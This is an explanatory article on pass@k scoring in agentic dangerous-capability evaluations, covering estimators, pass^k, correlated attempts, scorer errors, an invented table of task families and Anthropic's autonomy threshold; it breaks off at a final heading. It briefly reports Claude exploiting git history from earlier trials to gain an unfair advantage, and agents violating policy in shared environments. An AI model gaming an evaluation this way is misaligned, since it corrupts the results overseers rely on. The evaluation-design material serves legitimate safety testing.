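# Pass@k scoring in agentic capability evaluations: what pass@10 over task families does and does not show

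## What pass@k measures and what changes when a task has many steps

Pass@k is the probability that an AI system succeeds at least once in k attempts at the same task. Researchers first used it for language models that write short pieces of code. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have since adopted it for agents, which are language models that take several steps using tools such as a command line.

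A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could carry out all or a substantial part of something harmful, often a cyberattack or self-replication. The results matter because some developers have said they will act when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous capability, called capability thresholds. The evaluator gives the agent a written task and some tools in a sealed-off computing environment. The agent works until it declares itself finished or uses up its budget of time, tool calls or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). A scorer, either a program or a person, then decides whether the attempt succeeded. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that may write that it has booked a flight, but succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database.

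The same agent can fail a task with many steps on one attempt and solve it on another. A language model draws each token from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws the less likely ones. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. It found that attempts differ even at temperature 0, where the model should always take the most likely token, because of rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers batch requests. In one pair of attempts at an issue in the Django web framework, the first 93 tokens match. At the 94th they diverge: one attempt searches a single file and puts its patch in the wrong place, while the other searches the whole directory, finds the right place and solves the task. Fixing the random seed only partly helps.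 In *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on assessing changes to agents, all 40 probe inputs gave reproducible outputs within one computing process, but 14 gave different outputs in another.

An agent's environment also affects its score. In internal experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic found a gap of 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. An agent's success rate on a task therefore depends on the model, its tools, its budget and its environment together, and a single attempt is one sample from that rate. When the worry is that something might happen even once, it is reasonable to ask both how often the agent succeeds and whether it succeeds at all in ten tries, and pass@10 measures the second.

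### Origins in code generation

The idea goes back to *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), which describes a system that translated pseudocode into C++ programs line by line. The system could compile and test a limited number of candidate programs. *SPoC* reported the "success rate at B", the share of problems for which the system produced an accepted program within B trials. With 100 trials, the rate rose from about a quarter to 44.7%.

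Two details of that setup were lost later. The system tried its candidates in order of estimated probability without repeating any combination, so the trials were a search, not independent draws. It also had to use public tests to choose a single program, which was then graded on hidden tests.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the measure its present name and form. They tested Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, on 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each (a unit test is a small program that checks another program's output). Codex-S, a version with extra training, solved 37.7% of the problems with a single sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, at least one sample passed all the tests on 77.5% of the problems.

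This was an almost ideal setting for the measure. Each sample was one short function, and running the tests identified a correct one with almost no effort, so nobody had to read the wrong samples, even if there were 99 of them.

### The formula and its estimators

Let p be the success rate on one task. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and therefore

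pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Chen and colleagues show three of their problems, which a single Codex sample solves with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten samples, the chance that at least one is correct rises to 84% for the second problem but only 5% for the third. With a hundred samples, the chance for the third would be 39%.

Solving the formula for the success rate of a single attempt gives p = 1 − (1 − pass@k)^(1/k). A pass@10 of 50% corresponds to a success rate of 6.7%, or about one success in fifteen attempts. The table gives other values, along with the probability that all ten attempts succeed.

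| Success rate on one attempt | At least one success in ten (pass@10) | Ten successes in ten (pass^10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | about 0 |
| 5% | 40% | about 0 |
| 6.7% | 50% | about 0 |
| 10% | 65% | about 0 |
| 25% | 94% | about 0 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 75% | above 99.9% | 5.6% |
| 90% | above 99.9% | 35% |
| 99% | above 99.9% | 90% |

Pass@10 changes mostly at success rates below 25%. Above that it barely changes, so an agent that succeeds half the time scores about the same as one that nearly always succeeds. Converting pass@1 to pass@10 works for a single task, but not for an average over tasks or task families of unequal difficulty. It also assumes that both scores come from the same settings. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since more varied samples help when only one has to be right. Published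 pass@1 and pass@100 scores may therefore describe differently tuned systems.

Nobody knows p, of course. The evaluator runs n attempts, counts c successes and has to work from those two numbers. The obvious move is to put c/n in place of p. Chen and colleagues showed that this gives answers that are too low on average, and they used another estimator:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and it equals zero when b is larger than a. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of the n attempts, and C(n − c, k) of those picks contain only failures, so the fraction is the share of picks without a success. Each pick is a set of k independent attempts, so its chance of containing only failures is (1 − p)^k. The expected share of picks without a success is therefore also (1 − p)^k, and the estimator is correct on average for any n that is at least k.

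If a model succeeds on 3 of 20 attempts, a random selection of ten contains no successes only when all three are among the ten left out. The probability of that is 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 = 0.105, so the pass@10 estimate is 0.895. Using 3/20 as the success probability p instead gives 1 − 0.85^10 = 0.803.

The two estimates differ because the evaluator doesn't know the true success rate. If it is 15%, the exact pass@10 is 0.803, but the count of successes will vary when the 20-attempt experiment is repeated, sometimes 1 and sometimes 5. Over many repetitions, the combinatorial estimator averages the correct 0.803, while the plug-in version averages about 0.72. The plug-in average is too low because pass@10 climbs steeply at low success rates and then flattens, so an unlucky count lowers the estimate more than a lucky count raises it.

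An estimate that is right on average can still be uninformative for a single task. When n = k = 10, the only possible sample is all ten attempts, so the estimate is 0 if none succeeded and 1 if any did, whether one or nine. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) notes more generally that the estimate turns into a yes/no indicator as k approaches n. For a task with a true pass@10 of 50%, ten attempts are equally likely to give an estimate of 0 or 1. Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise, but it helps much less in a suite with only a handful of tasks.

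Twenty attempts per task give a finer scale, with a pass@10 estimate of 0% for no successes, 50% for one, 76% for two and 89.5% for three. This is awkward for any rule that requires pass@10 on a task to exceed 50%, because one success in ten attempts gives an estimate of 100% and meets the requirement, while one success in twenty gives exactly 50% and does not.

The estimator is undefined when k is larger than n, and Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that a different estimator would not generally solve the problem. If an evaluation records only how many of n attempts succeeded on each task in a pool, the counts determine pass@k for k up to n. Beyond n, they generally leave a range of possible values, however many tasks the evaluator adds. For example, if an agent attempts each task once and solves half of them, pass@10 could be 99.9%, if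 every task has a 50% success rate, or 50%, if the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Single attempts at more tasks would not distinguish these cases. Estimating pass@k beyond n requires either more attempts per task or an assumption about how difficulty varies across tasks.

### Succeeding every time

The opposite question is whether an agent succeeds on every one of k attempts. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced the measure pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") for it. Their benchmark has agents handle shop returns and airline bookings for simulated customers, where a system that gets it right once in eight conversations is no use to anyone. For independent attempts at one task, pass^k is p^k. The estimator mirrors the earlier one:

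C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The estimate of pass^k is the share of possible k-attempt picks that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten attempts and k = 5, it is 126/252, or 50%, while the estimate of pass@5 from the same data is 100%. Yao and colleagues connect pass@k with the discovery of solutions and pass^k with reliability. Both equal the success rate at k = 1. As k increases, the gap between them can grow but not shrink, and the gaps measured on real coding agents are wide.

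Whether pass@k or pass^k matters for a dangerous capability depends on the threat. Someone who can retry in private needs only one success, so pass@k is the relevant measure. A plan with ten steps that must all work on the first try looks more like pass^10, but its steps are different tasks with different success rates, so neither formula applies directly.

### What changes when the task is long

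The most obvious change is that each attempt takes much more computation. A Codex sample was one function, whereas the 60,000 attempts of Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens and 1.88 million tool calls, or about 426,000 tokens and 31 calls per attempt. Chen and colleagues took 200 samples per problem. At the agents' rate, 200 attempts would use about 85 million tokens per task. Those tasks were coding issues, and multi-day operations would probably use more. Evaluators therefore choose a smaller n. The protocol in *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on speeding up agent training, specifies three attempts per task and reports pass@3, so each task is recorded only as solved or unsolved.

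When a task has many steps, pass@k also depends on the budget for each attempt. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* extends the notation to pass@(k, T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may interact with the environment for at most T rounds. At T = 0, the agent has to answer from memory. If a task needs thirty rounds and the evaluator stops every attempt at twenty, pass@k is zero for every k, even if the agent would succeed with more rounds. Singh and Singh likewise treat the success rate as a different quantity when the resource cap or the scorer changes. A pass@10 score is therefore hard to compare with other scores unless its budget is reported.

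The derivation also assumes that attempts are independent. Code samples can't affect each other, but an agent changes the machine it works on, so one attempt can affect another. *SWE-Residual* (2026) defines the "residual state" as the final state left by an attempt that the agent submitted as complete but that failed the hidden tests. In tasks on a code repository, this is the altered code. In Terminal-Bench, it is the entire machine, including installed software and running processes. An agent that starts a second attempt from this state is working on a different task, which may be harder or already half finished.

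Leftovers from earlier attempts can raise the score. On some internal evaluations, Anthropic noticed Claude gaining an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the log of changes to the code) from previous trials. Leftovers can also make attempts fail together, and so can unrelated faults. If the test machine has too little memory for the task, all ten attempts may crash for the same reason, and the evaluator learns about as much from the ten failures as from one.

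The size of such effects is rarely reported. *agent-risk* measured it in a different situation, where two agents worked one after the other in a shared environment and the outcome was a policy violation rather than a success. Over 1,600 such relays, the first agent violated the policy in 16.9% of cases and the second in 11.5%. Both did so in 8.5% of relays, compared with the roughly 2% expected if the violations were independent. The chance of at least one violation was therefore about 20%, rather than the 26% predicted by independence. The same arithmetic would apply to ten attempts by one agent. If successes tend to occur together, 1 − (1 − p)^10 overestimates pass@10. In the extreme case where all ten attempts succeed or fail together, pass@10 is no higher than the success rate.

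Good protocols deal with most of this by resetting everything between attempts. *ThunderSync* resets the environment and the agent's history for each attempt and provides no feedback from earlier ones. The evaluators record infrastructure faults separately and may rerun an attempt only if such a fault spoiled it. Refusals, mistakes and exhausted budgets count as failures.

A clean reset between trials makes the pass@k formula valid but the evaluation less realistic, because a real intruder would remember the first nine tries, and the defender might too. *VRL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of computer-control tasks, deliberately lets agents carry information from one trial to the next. It also treats the number of trials remaining as part of the agent's situation, since an agent with nine tries left can risk using some of them to explore. One of its measures is how often an agent recovers after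 a failed first trial. This is worth measuring, but it differs from pass@k, and neither can be calculated from the other.

### Who picks out the success

Pass@k gives full credit if at least one of k attempts is correct, even if nobody could tell which one. Chen and colleagues describe it as the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle that knows the unit tests. In their results for Codex-S, most of the gain from repeated sampling depended on that oracle. A single sample was correct on 37.7% of problems. With 100 samples, the tests found a correct one on 77.5% of problems, but choosing the sample with the highest average token log-probability, a measure of the model's own confidence, gave a correct one on only 44.5%.

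In some dangerous tasks, the person can easily tell whether an attempt worked, as when someone trying to break into a computer system gets in. But someone who asks a model for ten versions of a laboratory procedure has to test them, which takes materials and months, so pass@10 overstates the help they got. What a pass@10 result shows about risk therefore depends partly on whether the person in the threat scenario has anything like the evaluator's scorer.

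The scorer can also be wrong, and repeated attempts make some of its errors matter more. Suppose it mistakenly accepts 2% of failed attempts, independently each time. An agent that cannot do the task at all would then have a pass@10 of 18%. More attempts also don't help if the scorer rejects the same correct answer every time. Anthropic reports in a guide that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results. A researcher then found, among other problems, that the scorer rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive set of tools, the score was 95%. According to the same guide, scoring by code is cheap and reproducible but can fail when an agent finds a valid solution nobody foresaw. A language model handles open-ended work better, but its verdicts vary and need calibration against human judgment. Human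 experts are the standard for the other two, but they are slow and expensive, and having them score ten long attempts per task costs ten times as much as scoring one.

### Unit tests counted as attempts

The estimator accepts any two whole numbers, so it returns a plausible probability even when they count the wrong thing. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) reports that the code for its own benchmark, CodeBench, had set n to the number of unit tests run on a single submission and c to the number of tests that passed.

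In the paper's worked example, two submissions each pass 40% of their tests and fail their tasks. The first passes 4 of 10 tests, and misapplying the pass@5 formula to individual tests gives it a score of 1 − C(6, 5)/C(10, 5) = 0.976. The second passes 2 of 5 and gets 1.000. The scores are this high because the formula treats each passed test as a separate attempt that solved the whole task, and the second is higher only because its task has fewer tests. On simulated data for three agents, the same mistake produced scores of 0.96 to 0.98, while counting whole attempts gave scores of 0.00 to 0.12.

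Jiang and colleagues claim that current benchmarks misapply pass@k in this way, but their evidence doesn't support such a broad claim. They demonstrate the error in CodeBench, on synthetic data, and do not show it in anyone else's published results. Their proposed remedy, "reliability@k", is the estimator of Chen and colleagues with n again defined as the number of attempts. That is ordinary pass@k, which still gives credit when only one of k attempts succeeds.

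It is still easy to confuse parts of an attempt with whole attempts. In a small trial by the same authors, an agent made one attempt at each of five real tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Its submissions passed 80% of the hidden tests on average, but it solved only one of the five tasks. One failed submission passed all 644 tests of existing behavior but neither of the two tests of the requested change. The same confusion can arise in agent evaluations that track milestones, the intermediate states on the way to completing a task. An agent that reaches four of ten milestones has made one failed attempt.

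## A worked table of twenty task families at three difficulty levels

Someone who reads that an agent's "pass@10 exceeds 50% on 14 of 20 task families" can't infer from that sentence what the agent did. The next few pages use an invented agent, with invented tasks and success rates, so that every success rate is known in advance.

A task family is a group of tasks that test the same skill and share most of their design. Designers create variants of a task by changing its conditions to make it easier or harder. In a family about repairing a database, they might tell the agent which file is broken in the easy variant, give it an error message in the medium one, and say only that some customers' orders are missing in the hard one. The example has 20 families, each with an easy, a medium and a hard variant, for 60 tasks in all.

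The agent is good at six of the families (group A). In eight others it nearly always manages the easy variant but rarely the other two (group B). It can hardly do the remaining six at all (group C).

| Group | Families | Success rate on one attempt (easy, medium, hard) | Pass@10 (easy, medium, hard) | Mean pass@10 of the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 90%, 60%, 30% | above 99.9%, above 99.9%, 97% | 99% |
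| B | 8 | 80%, 10%, 1% | above 99.9%, 65%, 9.6% | 58% |
| C | 6 | 5%, 0.5%, 0% | 40%, 4.9%, 0% | 15% |

Each pass@10 is 1 − (1 − p)^10. For the hard variant in group A, that is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. A family's score is the plain average of its three variants' pass@10 values, so a group B family scores (1.00 + 0.65 + 0.10)/3 = 0.58.

The 58% average is the chance of at least one success if someone picks one of the three variants at random and lets the agent try it ten times. But more than half of the group B score comes from the easy variant, and on the hard variant the agent succeeds once in a hundred attempts. A reader who sees only "58%" might think the agent is middling on all three variants, but it isn't middling on any of them.

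### Three headlines from one agent

Suppose the evaluator counts a family as passed when its score is above 50%. The score could be the success rate on one attempt or pass@10, and it could come from one variant or from the average of all three. The table shows how many of the 20 families pass under each choice.

| Variants used | Success rate on one attempt | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy variant only | 14 | 14 |
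| Average of all three | 6 | 14 |
| Hard variant only | 0 | 6 |

An evaluator could therefore report any of these about the same agent:

- Its pass@10 exceeds 50% on 14 of 20 task families.
- Its pass@10 exceeds 50% on the hardest variants of 6 of 20 task families.
- On the hardest variants, it succeeds more than half the time on a single attempt in 0 of 20 task families.

All three are true. The 14 includes the eight group B families, which no longer count when only the hard variant is scored. The 6 includes only group A, where the agent solves the hard variant on 30% of attempts and so has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten. The zero means that, on every hard variant, a single attempt is more likely to fail than to succeed. One attempt at each of the 20 hard variants would still produce about two successes on average (6 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.01 = 1.9).

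The cut-off and the number of attempts matter as much as the choice of variants. With a cut-off of 60% instead of 50%, the group B families fall just short and the headline count drops from 14 to 6. With a cut-off of 10%, all 20 families pass. If the evaluator keeps the 50% cut-off but reports pass@5, each group B family scores 49% and the count is again 6. At pass@6, each scores 51% and the count is 14. One extra attempt moves eight families at once because the invented families in a group are identical, and real families would cross the cut-off at different points. But a real count can also change sharply when several families score close to the cut-off, and a reader who sees only the count can't tell whether they do.

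With enough attempts, even group C passes. At about 140 attempts per variant, the agent will almost certainly solve the easy variant at least once and has about a 50% chance of solving the medium one at least once, which lifts the family average just above 50%. All 20 families would then count as passed, even though the agent never solves the hard variant in six of them.

### What ten attempts per variant would report

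So far the success rates have been known exactly, but a real evaluator has to estimate them. The obvious way to measure pass@10 is to run ten attempts at each variant, 600 in total. On average, this would give a count of about 11.6, below the true count of 14.

With exactly ten attempts per variant, a variant's estimated pass@10 is 100% if any attempt succeeded and 0% otherwise. A family's estimated score is therefore the fraction of its three variants that the agent solved at least once. It can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and it is above 50% when the agent solved at least two variants.

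The chance that the agent solves a given variant at least once in ten attempts is just that variant's true pass@10. This gives the chance that a family counts:

- In group A, the easy variant is practically certain, so the family misses out only if both the medium and the hard variant go unsolved. The chance of that is 0.0001 × 0.028, or about three in a million.
- In group B, the easy variant is again practically certain. The medium variant goes unsolved with probability 0.349 and the hard one with probability 0.904, so both do with probability 0.349 × 0.904 = 0.315. The family counts with probability 0.685.
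- In group C, the agent never solves the hard variant, so it has to solve both of the others. The chance is 0.401 × 0.049 = 0.020.

The expected count adds these up over the families:

6 × 1.00 + 8 × 0.685 + 6 × 0.020 = 11.6

Each family is a yes/no outcome with some probability q, which has variance q(1 − q), and the variances of independent outcomes add. Group A contributes almost nothing, group B contributes 8 × 0.685 × 0.315 = 1.73, and group C contributes 6 × 0.020 × 0.980 = 0.12. The total is about 1.84, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 1.4 families.

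An evaluator who ran this plan many times on the same agent would report 10 to 13 families passed about 87% of the time, and 14 or more about 7% of the time. Two runs would differ by two or more families about four times in ten. So if a developer's new model passes two more families than the old one, the difference could easily be luck.

The count is too low on average even though the estimator of Chen and colleagues is correct on average for every variant and every family score. A group B family gets an estimate of 33% in about 32% of evaluations, 67% in about 62%, and 100% in about 6%, and these average out to the true 58%. But the headline count depends only on whether each family's estimate is above 50%. A group B family falls below that line in nearly a third of evaluations, and an estimate of 100% doesn't make up for this because it adds no more to the count than an estimate of 67%.

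The estimated count can also be too high. On the hard variants alone, the true count is 6, but the expected count from ten attempts is 6.6. The agent has a 1% success rate on each of the eight hard variants in group B, so there is a 55% chance that at least one of the 80 attempts succeeds. When one does, the estimated pass@10 for that variant is 100% and the family counts, even though the variant's true pass@10 is below 10%.

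Doubling the attempts doesn't fix this. With 20 attempts per variant, a single success gives a pass@10 estimate of exactly 50%. Suppose a group B family is certain to pass its easy variant, succeeds once on the medium variant and never succeeds on the hard one. It averages exactly 50%, so it just misses the requirement of more than 50%. A group B family's chance of counting falls from 68% to 66%, and the expected total falls to 11.3. With 100 attempts per variant, the chance rises to 95% and the expected total to 13.6, but few evaluators could pay for the 6,000 long agent runs this would take. Publishing the number of successes for each variant would require no extra runs and would show readers which families are near the 50% threshold.

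### The average success rate does not fix pass@10

Evaluators could also skip families and report one average over all tasks. The invented agent's average success rate over all 60 variants is 31%. Putting 31% into the formula gives a pass@10 of 97%, but the real average pass@10 is 58%.

The formula holds for one task, so an evaluator has to apply it to each task before averaging. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training changes the reasoning of language models, writes out the pass@k of a whole set of N tasks:

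pass@k = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

Here p_i is the success rate on task i.

Pass@10 depends on how success rates are spread across tasks as well as on their average. If an agent has a 10% success rate on each of ten tasks, pass@10 for the set is 65%. If it always solves one of the ten and never solves the other nine, the average success rate is still 10%, but pass@10 is only 10% because retrying changes nothing. For a given average, pass@k is highest when all tasks have the same success rate. It is lowest, and equal to the average, when the agent either always or never solves each task.

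*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) provides some evidence about which extreme real agents resemble. It uses data from 26 AI systems that attempted 228 software tasks, often several times each. The tasks were built by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. The paper's baseline model predicts a system's success rate on a task from how long the task takes a human. When one system ran the same task repeatedly, the runs were all successes or all failures in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the model's predictions were the true rates and the runs were independent.

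The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty for a particular system, so it solves many of them almost always or almost never. Runs of the same task could also be correlated for some other reason, and success counts from a single batch can't distinguish the two explanations. In both cases, retries in that batch helped less than the predicted success rates would suggest.

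The average success rate can also change while pass@k barely changes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) tested a language model on 507 business tasks before and after extra training. The tasks covered five areas, such as retail and banking support, and the average success rate rose in all five, by between 4 and 15 percentage points. At pass@5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable. The extra training seems to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already sometimes do. The two versions would look the same under a capability threshold based on pass@20, although someone with only one try would succeed more often with the version that had extra training.

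*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) handles unequal success rates by estimating their spread. It treats the tasks' rates as draws from a Beta distribution, or a mixture of several. A Beta distribution is a curve over the range from 0 to 1 that can be flat, have a hump in the middle, or form a U, with most tasks almost never or almost always solved. The method picks the curve that best fits the observed counts of successes, then computes pass@k from it, even for k larger than the number of attempts.

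At an average success rate of 50%, pass@10 depends heavily on how success rates vary across tasks. It is 99.9% if every task has the same rate, 91% if the rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and 62% if most are close to 0 or 100% (a Beta distribution with both parameters at 0.1).

The Beta curve is the kind of assumption that Singh and Singh showed is needed to estimate results for k larger than the number of attempts. It did fairly well in tests on mathematics and science questions. From five attempts per question, Tironi and colleagues estimated two measures at k = 60: pass^60, and the average of pass@1 through pass@60. The mean error was 1.4 to 6.6 percentage points depending on the dataset, compared with 13 to 15 points for plugging in the observed rates. When the number of attempts was at least k, the estimator of Chen and colleagues was more accurate, and Tironi and colleagues recommend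 it for that case.

A small test can't establish much. In the same work, 30 mathematics problems with five attempts at each gave 95% confidence intervals 25 to 30 points wide. Those were reasoning questions, not agent tasks, but the invented table has only twenty families.

### Three difficulty bands in a real benchmark

*ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides real data by difficulty level. The designers sorted its 107 tasks into easy, medium and hard. The tasks come from operations research, the mathematics of planning things like delivery routes and staff schedules. The agent gets a written brief and several data files, and has 45 minutes to write a program that produces a plan. A hidden scorer then checks whether the plan obeys all the rules and is good enough.

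One agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro running in Claude Code, attempted every task three times. The third row of the table is calculated from the first, and the other rows are the published results.

| | Easy (32 tasks) | Medium (41 tasks) | Hard (34 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 39.6% | 28.5% | 13.7% |
| Solved at least once in three attempts (pass@3) | 56.3% | 43.9% | 32.4% |
| Pass@3 if all tasks in the band had equal rates | 78% | 63% | 36% |
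| Solved three times in three (pass^3) | 21.9% | 14.6% | 2.9% |

Retries reduce the ratio between success rates on easy and hard tasks but barely change the difference in percentage points. On a single attempt, the agent is 2.9 times as likely to solve an easy task as a hard one, and with three attempts it is 1.7 times as likely, while the difference only falls from 25.9 points to 23.9. Similarly, in the invented table, the ratio falls from 6.4 to 2.5 between one attempt and ten, while the difference only falls from 51 points to 49. Anyone who claims that retries "narrow the gap" between easy and hard tasks should therefore specify whether they mean the ratio or the difference in percentage points.

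The hard band's 32.4% is also based on few successes. The agent solved 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once, and the published rates imply 14 successes in 102 attempts. It solved one task three times, so the other 11 successes are spread over ten tasks, nine of which it solved exactly once. Another three attempts at each task could easily have missed several of these nine and solved others.

The observed 56% on the easy tasks, compared with 78% for equal rates, is another sign that success rates vary within a band. The agent never solved 14 of the 32 easy tasks and solved seven of them every time. With equal rates, it would have solved about two every time. In the hard band, the observed 32% differs from the 36% for equal rates by about one task out of 34, which is little evidence of how the rates vary there.

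Li and colleagues took two of the three runs from repeated trials in one job. For the third, they used the complete run whose results were closest to those in the paper's main table. Picking a run because it looks typical probably makes the runs seem more alike than three fresh ones would be, at least in their overall rates. The effect on pass@3 is less clear, because pass@3 depends on whether the runs succeed on the same tasks.

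### Sixty variants are not sixty pieces of evidence

The invented evaluation has 600 attempts, 60 variants and 20 families. A report could give any of these numbers as the sample size, and the choice affects how precise the result looks.

Repeated attempts at one task improve the estimate of that task's success rate but provide no information about other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent with 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, whose success rates they drew at random between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 48%. Incorrectly treating all 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while correctly grouping them by task gave 7.3. More attempts per task would shrink the first figure further but would hardly reduce the second, because there would still be only 20 tasks.

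Variants of one family cause a milder form of the same problem. They usually share instructions, tools, files and a scorer. If the agent can't operate a program that the whole family depends on, it fails all three variants for that one reason. If the scorer has a bug, all three results may be wrong. The hard variant is often the easy one with some help removed, so an agent that solves the hard variant can nearly always solve the easy one, and the easy result adds little. METR's suite has 228 tasks in 79 families. Nguyen and Fithian treat tasks from the same family in that suite as correlated, and METR gives tasks from large families less weight because of this correlation.

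Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much this can matter for ordinary question-and-answer tests by comparing the usual standard error with a clustered one, which allows for correlated scores on questions in the same group. The clustered error was three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. It was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which has the same school mathematics problems in many languages. Of the three, MGSM's translations of one problem are probably the most similar to variants of one agent task.

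A formula from survey sampling, Kish's design effect, turns this into an effective sample size. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, gives it as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the average number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. The evaluator divides the number of items by the result. With 60 variants in families of three:

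- If the variants have nothing in common (ρ = 0), they are worth 60 independent tasks.
- If ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 2 and they are worth 30.
- If they always succeed or fail together (ρ = 1), the design effect is 3 and they are worth 20, one per family.

Miller's result for MGSM corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28, if each problem appears in ten languages. At that value, the 60 variants would provide as much information as about 38 independent tasks. The value may differ for agent tasks and would need checking, since ρ depends on how the designers made the variants.

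The headline "14 of 20" counts families, which avoids treating the variants as separate evidence but leaves a sample of 20. If the families were a random sample of all the skills that matter, 14 of 20 would be 70% with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, even if the evaluator knew every success rate exactly. *GYROval* also cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for clustered standard errors, well above the 20 families here, because the errors tend to come out too small with fewer groups. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on deciding when an evaluation has enough data, notes that evaluation data are nested like this almost everywhere and that analysts rarely account for it.

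The families aren't a random sample. Designers choose skills they think matter and know how to test, and as Milletarì and Kundu point out, more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Families may also overlap. If six of the 20 depend on the agent's ability to read a long log file, one improvement in that ability could raise the count by six.

### "Hardest" means the hardest that someone wrote

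The hard variant of a family is only the hardest of the three in the suite, and adding other variants would change the headline even if the agent stayed the same. If the designers of the invented evaluation added a fourth variant to each family, so difficult that the agent never solves it, the average pass@10 of a group B family would fall from 58% to 44%, and the headline would drop from 14 families to 6. If they instead added three trivial variants to each family, every family would average above 50% and the headline would be 20 of 20.

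Adding the trivial variants would not change a count on the hardest variants alone, but adding the impossible ones would reduce it from 6 to 0. So "6 of 20 on the hardest variants" depends on the suite as much as on the agent, and a reader needs to know what the hard variants require. If they leave out obstacles that a real attempt would meet, such as a defender who responds, passing them shows less than the word "hardest" suggests. Failing them isn't very reassuring if they are harder than a real attempt would be.

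The labels may also not match how hard the tasks are for an agent. *ORAgentBench* set difficulty in advance with a rubric of six features, including the amount of data and how tightly the constraints depend on each other. Success fell from easy to medium to hard for most of the 14 agents tested, but GPT-5.3-Codex solved 44% of the medium tasks and only 31% of the easy ones, and Kimi K2.6 solved 37% and 31%. These figures come from one run each on a few dozen tasks, so part of the reversal may be noise. Difficulty labels set in advance are predictions about the agent, and evaluators can check them by publishing success rates for each level.

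An agent that succeeds often on every variant in a suite may still be unable to chain the skills together outside it. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that success rates on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of some self-replication skills rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but that the institute judged models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

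## Anthropic's 2024 autonomy threshold of one success in ten attempts

Anthropic once tied its training decisions to the number of tasks a model solved at least once in ten attempts. The rule dates from the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023), in which the company promised stronger precautions as its models became more dangerous. The policy groups these precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model with early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help would need ASL-3, which meant enough security to make theft of the model by anyone other than a state unlikely.

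To look for those early signs, Anthropic would give the model tasks that a human expert could finish in roughly two to eight hours. The tasks tested skills a model might need to gather resources and keep itself running. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it reached the warning threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. The policy listed five tasks, so the model had to pass at least three.

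Each attempt could use up to about $1,000 of computation, a limit Anthropic chose to match the cost of an expert's eight-hour day. A full round of fifty attempts could therefore cost about $50,000, although evaluators could stop an attempt early if the model was clearly making no progress. The plan also included a lot of elicitation, which is work on prompts, tools and training to bring out what a model can do. Anthropic would train the model on similar tasks beforehand and make it less likely to refuse. A person would read the transcripts afterwards to check whether the model had failed for a fixable reason, such as getting stuck in a loop.

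### The result for Claude 3

Claude 3 was the first model family to go through the whole process. In its 2024 model card, Anthropic reports testing a version of Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in the family, that refused fewer requests. The model failed at least three of the five tasks, so it passed at most two, and an alarm required three. It passed a simplified version of one task and got part of the way through some others, but not reliably. It failed mostly because it gave up too easily, made things up, couldn't debug errors or made simple mistakes.

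The evaluators sometimes ran fewer than ten attempts. They sometimes started with a strictly easier version of a task, since a model that can't do the easier version can't do the full one either. If the model repeatedly made no meaningful progress, they stopped before the tenth attempt.

Running fewer attempts saves money but makes a rare success less likely to appear. An agent with a 10% success rate fails five times in a row 59% of the time, compared with 35% for ten in a row. The transcripts probably made up for some of the lost evidence, since an attempt that never gets past the opening steps is stronger evidence of inability than one that nearly works. Three failed tasks were also enough to settle the result, so nobody needed to finish testing the other two.

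### Why one success was enough

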